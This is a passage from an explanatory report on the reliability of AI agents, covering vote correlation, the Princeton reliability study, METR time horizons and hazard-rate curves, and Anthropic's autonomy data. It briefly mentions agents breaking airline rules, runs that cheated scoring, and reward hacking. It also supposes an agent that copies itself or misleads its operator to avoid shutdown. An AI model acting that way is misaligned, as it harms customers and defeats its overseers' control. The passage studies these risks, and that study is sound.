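Shared errors can also persist from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues repeated their planning experiment with the model Qwen3.5-9B, a correct plan lost the vote in both runs on 25 tasks. On 24 of them, the same wrong plan won both times. In those 24 cases, an operator who repeated the vote as a precaution would have gained false confidence in a wrong plan.

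GPT-4o-mini repeated wrong plans less often when the method of generating plans changed. On one task, a wrong plan received 25 of 32 votes under one prompt and only one vote under another. So varying the prompt can sometimes keep votes from converging on the same error, although different strategies didn't help in competition mathematics.

The effective number of votes measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is wrong. For a choice between two answers, Aksu shows that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding votes can't reduce the error rate to zero unless that share is zero, in which case correlation only slows the decline.

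Even a very low error floor matters in an exact procedure. Suppose that for one customer record in 10,000, the model usually makes the same misreading. The shop's 40,000 records would have about a 98% chance of including at least one such record, so voting would almost certainly leave an error in the migration. Because the error would be repeatable, somebody who found it could write a rule for it.

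An operator can also change how many votes a decision needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models. The model helped to choose a threshold for cases where wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. The shop could sensibly require more than a bare majority before an agent deletes the old database.

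But even a unanimous vote can be wrong. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates how often nine voters, who each err 20% of the time, reach a wrong decision when they sometimes rely on the same faulty evidence. Without shared failures, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If 10% of cases involve a shared failure that raises each voter's error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. If the shared failure raises the error rate to 90% instead, about a quarter of unanimous decisions are wrong, and an operator with limited time should check unanimous decisions before close votes.

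Pushkin and Abbé's LEAD looks ahead only when the votes disagree, so it misses unanimous errors. On the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's votes would have been unanimous for a wrong board so often that LEAD would almost never have succeeded with its usual 17 votes per step. Drawing 70 votes made at least one dissenting vote much more likely. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles, using about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

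## Repeated runs: how consistent agents are and whether their failures can be foreseen

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can run a whole task several times and count the successes to see how much the outcome depends on chance. Unlike voting, which merges several attempts at a step into one result, this keeps the result of each run separate. Researchers usually report two numbers: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

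Suppose an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, and its pass@8 is practically 100%. A second agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. It also succeeds 90% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Running each task once wouldn't reveal the difference between these agents.

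An operator who has an agent close a shop's books every night needs a high pass^k. If someone can retry a harmful action unnoticed, the inability claim holds only if pass@k is low. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about one chance in 15,000 of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8), but a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8).

Pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In the test, an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up records in a database, and issues refunds or changes and cancels bookings. Rabanser and colleagues report that a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When the key is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly every time would be marked as failing every time.

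### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers repeated each task under identical conditions, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

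Where possible, they also set the models to always pick the most probable token. Results still varied between runs because of tiny rounding differences in the computation, which depend on things like how busy the servers are. Models may be less consistent in ordinary use, where they pick tokens with some randomness.

The study scores each agent from 0 to 1 (best) on twelve metrics. The table gives the scores of three models on the airline tasks, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

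| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Kinds of action | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Order of actions | Runs take actions in the same order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | Runs use similar amounts of time and money | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
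| Robustness | Faults | Failing tools don't lower accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | New data formats don't lower accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Wording | Rephrased instructions don't lower accuracy | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate on average | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
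| | Brier score | Confidence is near 100% on successes and near 0% on failures | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Harm severity | Rule-breaking, when it happens, is mild | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | | | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because averaging would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

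The study's main finding is that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. In November 2026, the newest models on the study's live dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA. The dashboard had no results for later models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

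Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scale. Claude 3 Haiku fails about four airline tasks in five but has an overall reliability of 0.70, because failing the same task every time counts as consistent. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89, which is about 62% of the possible improvement over Haiku's reliability. Its accuracy gain is 74% of the possible improvement over Haiku's 20.5%. On the airline tasks, reliability therefore lags less than the raw scores suggest. The GAIA result is harder to explain by the scale. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored only 0.61 for consistency there, with an accuracy of 62.8%.

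Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability guarantees reliability only if an agent never fails. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, so their reliability needs to be studied separately.

### How consistent the agents were

The outcome score for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five give only 0.36. The February 2026 version of the study contained a statistical error that gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The later version corrects this error.

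The paper specifies five runs per task, but the airline scores in the table appear to come from three. Each accuracy corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks, and the outcome scores also fit three runs. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks and failed every time on two or three. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs, was therefore about 70%, and its pass@3, the share it passed at least once, was about 90%. If its chance of success had been 79.5% on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 50%. A large part of its failures therefore fell on a few tasks, where a trial run would reveal them.

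Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent, but its consistency came from failing 16 to 18 of the 26 tasks every time. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents had an outcome consistency score of 0.80, above GPT-5.5's 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

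Agents were also more consistent across runs in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. A different order is harmless in many tasks, but in the shop's migration it could mean deleting the old database before checking the new one.

Small changes to the instructions mattered more than technical failures. The researchers had a language model rewrite each request the way hurried people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. This sharply lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. Most models coped on the airline tasks, where few actions are possible even if the agent slightly misreads a request.

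The nearly perfect scores for tool faults are consistent with the experiments in which a single wrong tool result ruined most runs. About 90% of the faults in the Princeton study were explicit errors, such as timeouts and server errors. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software also automatically retried a faulty call up to three times. At the stated probabilities, only about 2% of calls would still have returned a fault to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes covered only part of what agents encounter in practice.

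### Calibration and discrimination

An inconsistent agent could still be safe to use if it warned of its failures. To measure how well agents do this, the researchers asked each one to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

Calibration measures how closely those ratings match the success rate. The researchers group runs with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run has the higher confidence. Ratings with no information about success would score 0.5.

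An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose which results to check. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its failures get the same rating as its successes.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, though agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, while their discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, had the lowest discrimination score. However, the top-ranked agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has good discrimination, with a score of 0.80, and scores 0.97 for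 calibration.

GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 on the airline tasks would be somewhat useful in practice. If its confidence on successes and on failures follows two bell curves of equal width, a clerk who reviewed the fifth of runs with the lowest confidence would see about 40% of the failures, twice as many as in a random fifth. About 15% of the unreviewed runs would still be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for suggestions that a person will read anyway, but not for refunds issued without review.

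These ratings also come too late to count as forecasts. An agent that reports low confidence after cancelling the wrong booking helps someone find the mistake but doesn't prevent it. When a step can't be undone, a warning is useful only if it comes before the agent acts.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested forecasts of that kind in mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures and estimated its chance of settling each. The estimates were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as probabilities, nearly the reverse of the pattern on GAIA. The result covers only one model and the 87 conjectures left after the researchers removed some that proved unsuitable. The model also kept only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, so the study did not test how well it could identify hopeless ones. Such forecasts could help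 someone decide which problems to try first, but not whether to rely on a particular attempt.

### How much harm the failures did

For the airline tasks, the researchers had a language model check each run for broken rules, such as accessing an account without verifying the customer's identity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models broke rules much less often, with violations in 64% of runs for Claude 3 Haiku and 6% for GPT-5.5.

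GPT-5.5's remaining violations were, on average, somewhat worse than medium severity. The severity metric weights each violation at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, then subtracts the average weight from 1, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.40 means an average weight of 0.6. Ten of the 15 agents on the dashboard score between 0.39 and 0.50, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these scores as generally high.

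GPT-5.5's combined safety score is still 0.96, because that score multiplies the average severity by the small share of runs with a violation. The severity score comes from another model's ratings of about five runs. For the accident claim, there is good evidence that rule-breaking has become rarer, but very little evidence about how severe the remaining cases are.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

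The Princeton tasks are long enough that an agent can fail them in many ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models for inconsistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, one original and three close variants. The model answers each question in a single turn without tools.

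The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they could get at least one answer right in every question family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives the top score to GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

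For the leading models, the drop is about what chance would produce. If four independent answers are each right 97% of the time, all four are right 89% of the time. The models evidently could do the task but made occasional errors, which is the kind of failure that voting can correct.

The failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on their exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. An agent that operates a program by looking at the screen is exposed to these perception errors, while one that copies text from one database to another avoids most of them.

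### Bias, variance and industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues asked whether bias or variance, the repeatable and the erratic parts of error, will dominate the failures of more capable AI, because the answer affects what kind of danger it would pose. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

One of their tests uses SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and automated tests check the repair. If an agent's code passes a given test with probability p, the bias² term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the incoherence for that test, which is the variance's share of the failure rate, is p. An agent that never passes the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has 0.9. Of the two imaginary agents with a 90%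 pass rate, the one that might fail any task therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, and the one that always fails the same tenth has 0.

The researchers mostly took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on multiple-choice science questions and questions about AI safety, and with the number of actions in software repair. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't establish that length causes incoherence, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

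Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to move toward it consistently, so variance made up more of their remaining error.

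Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions because an agent cannot undo them and try again. Letting models reason for longer helped only slightly, and it did not help Sonnet 4.

They infer from this that advanced AI on hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements support the claim about accidents better than the claim about goals.

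A rise in incoherence can be a sign of progress. If an agent goes from never passing a test to passing it half the time, its failures halve while its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. This effect might explain some of the trend with model size, but not the difference between long and short attempts that are about equally accurate.

An agent could also have a consistent goal and still produce erratic results. If it wanted to avoid being switched off, it might copy itself in one run, mislead its operator in another and do nothing in a third. A measure of variation in outcomes would count much of that as incoherence. In most of the experiments, the researchers could measure bias only against a known right answer, so those experiments leave out the open-ended settings where a hidden goal would matter most.

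Hägele and colleagues raise a further limit. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to cause most of the remaining errors as models improve, because greater capability removes the other errors. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers intended. Even if consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is the rarer failure, it could do more damage per case, and its share of total error doesn't measure that damage.

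### Foreseeing averages and single runs

An operator can forecast an agent's average success rate fairly well for tasks like those already tested. GPT-5.5's 79.5% on the airline tasks would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points if the 78 runs were independent. The actual margin is wider because runs of the same task resemble each other. The forecast doesn't apply to other kinds of work, as the same model's 62.8% on GAIA shows. Operators also need a new forecast whenever the model, the tools or the way people phrase requests changes.

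Failures that recur on the same task are also foreseeable. A few trial runs would have revealed the two or three airline tasks that GPT-5.5 always failed, and the airline could have sent those to a person. Bias, as Hägele and colleagues use the term, is the part of error that can be foreseen this way, but only if someone tests the right cases.

When an agent sometimes fails at a task, repeated trials can show that it is unreliable but not which run will fail. They can also miss the problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes three trials in a row 73% of the time, and its results then look the same as those of an agent that never fails. Afterwards, the agent's own confidence helps narrow down which runs failed but doesn't identify them for certain.

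The most harmful failures are the hardest to foresee because they are too rare to appear in tests of this size. Rabanser and colleagues cite an engineering standard that limits the probability of a dangerous failure to less than one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent stays below that rate would take about 300,000 runs without such a failure. Until tests of that size exist, operators have to use backups and approvals for every run that could do lasting damage, not just the runs that seem risky.

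## Statistics on task length: how success falls as tasks get longer

The best-known statistics on how AI agents' success rates change with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

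Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that software can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
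3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs that cheated the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for each task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

For a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here T is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The curve is log-logistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which makes b about 1.

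The two hours in a two-hour time horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon's 50% success rate is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. As with the airline tasks, a few trial runs would therefore reveal many of these failures.

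METR's definition of a task leaves out many exact procedures. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By that reasoning, the shop's migration is a task of perhaps a minute, repeated 40,000 times, though it would keep one clerk busy for months. A time horizon of a week would not show that an agent could complete the whole migration without a mistake.

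The measure captures part of the same difficulty. In its announcement of the paper (2025), METR explains the results by saying that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. But longer tasks in METR's collection may also need better planning or rarer knowledge, and the success rate doesn't distinguish failures of planning or knowledge from slips in execution.

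### From minutes to a work week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. On the new collection, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five hours.

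GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new collection of tasks, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models hadn't changed, so a horizon depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

The collection then had too few long tasks to measure newer models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

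METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is these models' 50% horizon, and their 80% horizon is still about a quarter as long, they would complete ten-hour tasks 80% of the time.

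Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If the inability claim relies on a harmful plan being ten times too long for today's agents, it would hold for about a year at the current rate.

### Work that is hard to score

Progress has been weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

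A likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when software can check the answer quickly. Most exact procedures are easy to check. For example, software can compare a copied address with the one in the old database. Models' weakness on tasks that are hard to check matters more for harmful plans that depend on judgment, or on feedback that takes weeks to arrive.

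Models also do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

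The size of that gap is doubtful because Naam's extrapolation converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons, and that conversion may be inaccurate for the newest models. The direction is easier to believe, because METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score much lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. For the accident claim, this means that someone who uses METR's chart to decide how much to delegate will probably delegate too much.

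### Uncertain human times

Every time horizon depends on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks, and those estimates are rough. METR typically has about four human attempts per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in November 2026 to test how much errors in the human task times matter. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful people's times suggest.

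The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this couldn't be tested with the available data.

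Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's curve, which treats each doubling of human time as making a task harder by the same amount. When they estimated this relation from the data, difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's did, particularly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also caution that the relation may change again for tasks longer than those METR had then tested.

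### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its hazard rate is then constant, and its chance of success is

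0.5^(t/T)

This is the p^n formula with the time a task takes a human in place of the number of steps. The 50% horizon T acts as a half-life, so the chance of success halves with each additional T of task length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Given how noisy the data were, this is close to the quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord judged that the formula fitted METR's results about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. A possible explanation for the fit is that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents seldom recover from a failed one. Ord presented this as a reasonable starting assumption for one collection of tasks, and one that better data might overturn.

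Human results already looked different. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that is the value at six hours. The contrast is stronger than he made it.)

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how long machines last. It adds a number k that lets the hazard rate change:

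0.5^((t/T)^k)

Hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The significant result for every model persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

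The human value of k, 0.37, fits the earlier observation. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the formula gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

Values of k changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from stretching the curve, so that models reached each success rate on longer tasks than before. If that continues, the ratio between the task length an agent can complete half the time and the length it can complete 99% of the time will stay the same, however long its 50% horizon becomes.

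The estimates for single models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which should have given it an unusually low k. But its estimated k was about the same as other models', and Ord could not explain why.

### The 99% horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. With constant hazard, its 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, times as long, which is about 14 minutes. With a Weibull curve, that ratio is raised to the power 1/k, where k is the curve's shape parameter. For k = 0.6, the ratio is 0.00086 and the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. For k = 0.8, the horizon is nearly five minutes.

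The log-logistic curve gives a much longer 99% horizon than the Weibull curve. Ord says it is twenty times longer, which would make the horizon here about 17 minutes. With b = 1, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon would be about 10 minutes. The table compares the three curves at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Log-logistic (b = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
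| 1 minute | 99.93% | 98.9% | 99.90% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Ord still slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible apart from the data, but it seems less plausible for very short tasks. With the human values of a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and k = 0.37, the Weibull curve implies that people succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 0.06 seconds, which can't be right. People in METR's tests may have failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, and a curve fitted to those failures would underestimate success on even shorter tasks.

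METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scorer, an agent that never made a mistake would score only 99%. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes the horizon even harder to measure, because estimates of 10, 14 and 17 minutes all fall inside it. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a tiny error in the measured rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

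So little is known about success rates near 99%, the rates that exact procedures depend on. If the migration is again treated as 40,000 one-minute tasks, the agent would get about 29 records wrong with constant hazard and about 450 with the Weibull curve, though both curves are compatible with the same 16-hour horizon. Neither number is a forecast, because copying a record is not much like METR's programming tasks.

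At the other end of the table, the constant-hazard curve makes agents look safer than the other curves do. It gives a harmful plan that would take a person 160 hours a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, while the others give 1 in 16 and 1 in 11. Retrying the same plan might help less than those odds suggest, since most tasks end the same way every time, but someone with several different plans would have several real chances. A safety argument that agents are unable to carry out such plans would have greatly understated the risk if it assumed a half-life.

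The delay before agents become reliable also depends on the curve. If all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under constant hazard, and about three years after it under the Weibull curve. Ord originally estimated four years, but he used the older doubling time of seven months. There is some support for assuming that all horizons grow at the same rate, since the original paper found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. METR expects the same at higher success rates but hasn't measured it.

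### Falling hazard and rising error rates

Hamilton's k comes from comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks, using METR's records of whether each run succeeded. It doesn't track an agent through a single task, so the falling hazard rate it implies can't show that an agent is less likely to make a mistake in the eighth hour than in the first. The result therefore doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, in which models made more mistakes later in a run, partly because of self-conditioning.

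Human time can also be a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs, because a person may spend most of a long task reading documentation that an agent takes in with a few tool calls. Suppose the number of steps grows with the square root of human time, so that a task four times as long takes twice as many steps. Suppose also that the agent's error rate per step rises during the run, so that its cumulative hazard over n steps grows as n^1.2. In human time, the cumulative hazard then grows as t^0.6, which gives a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The hazard rate per human minute therefore falls during the run even though the error rate per step rises.

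Differences in difficulty can produce the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard for each kind. It fails 27% of one-hour tasks, but its estimated risk of failure between the eighth and ninth hours is only 4.5%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing people of different ability could explain the human curve. The large share of tasks that always succeed or always fail suggests that such mixing also accounts for a good part of the agents' curve.

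Agents can also repair mistakes, particularly in programming, where failing tests expose many of them. If tests expose most of an agent's mistakes, the agent could make them more often as a run goes on and still fail only a few more runs.

None of this helps much with the migration, where every extra customer adds steps, few records are hard and a wrong address produces no error message. For such work, the rising error rates from controlled experiments are a better guide than a k of 0.6. To find out what happens within other kinds of long tasks, researchers would have to record when each run went wrong beyond repair, as well as how it ended.

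## Records of agents at work: long runs, accidents and unnoticed errors

### How long agents run unattended

In most tests of agents, a mistake harms nobody. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It uses data from sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that customers built on Claude models.

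Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of work stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The rise was smooth across model releases, so part of it probably came from people becoming more willing to leave the agent alone. From mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter while the number of users grew fast.

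Anthropic contrasts these stretches with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may still be true. METR's figure measures how long tasks take people, as Anthropic acknowledges, so an agent six times as fast as a person would do about four hours of such work in 42 minutes. The horizon is also set at a 50% success rate, which few people would accept for work they don't plan to check.

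New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In roughly a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among customers' own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so people supervised less where there were probably more steps to get wrong.

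Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one, but they probably aren't, since an agent that answers customers sends far more emails than one that edits code. The figure is also uncertain because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons and couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Mistakes in the reversible calls can also go uncorrected if nobody notices them.

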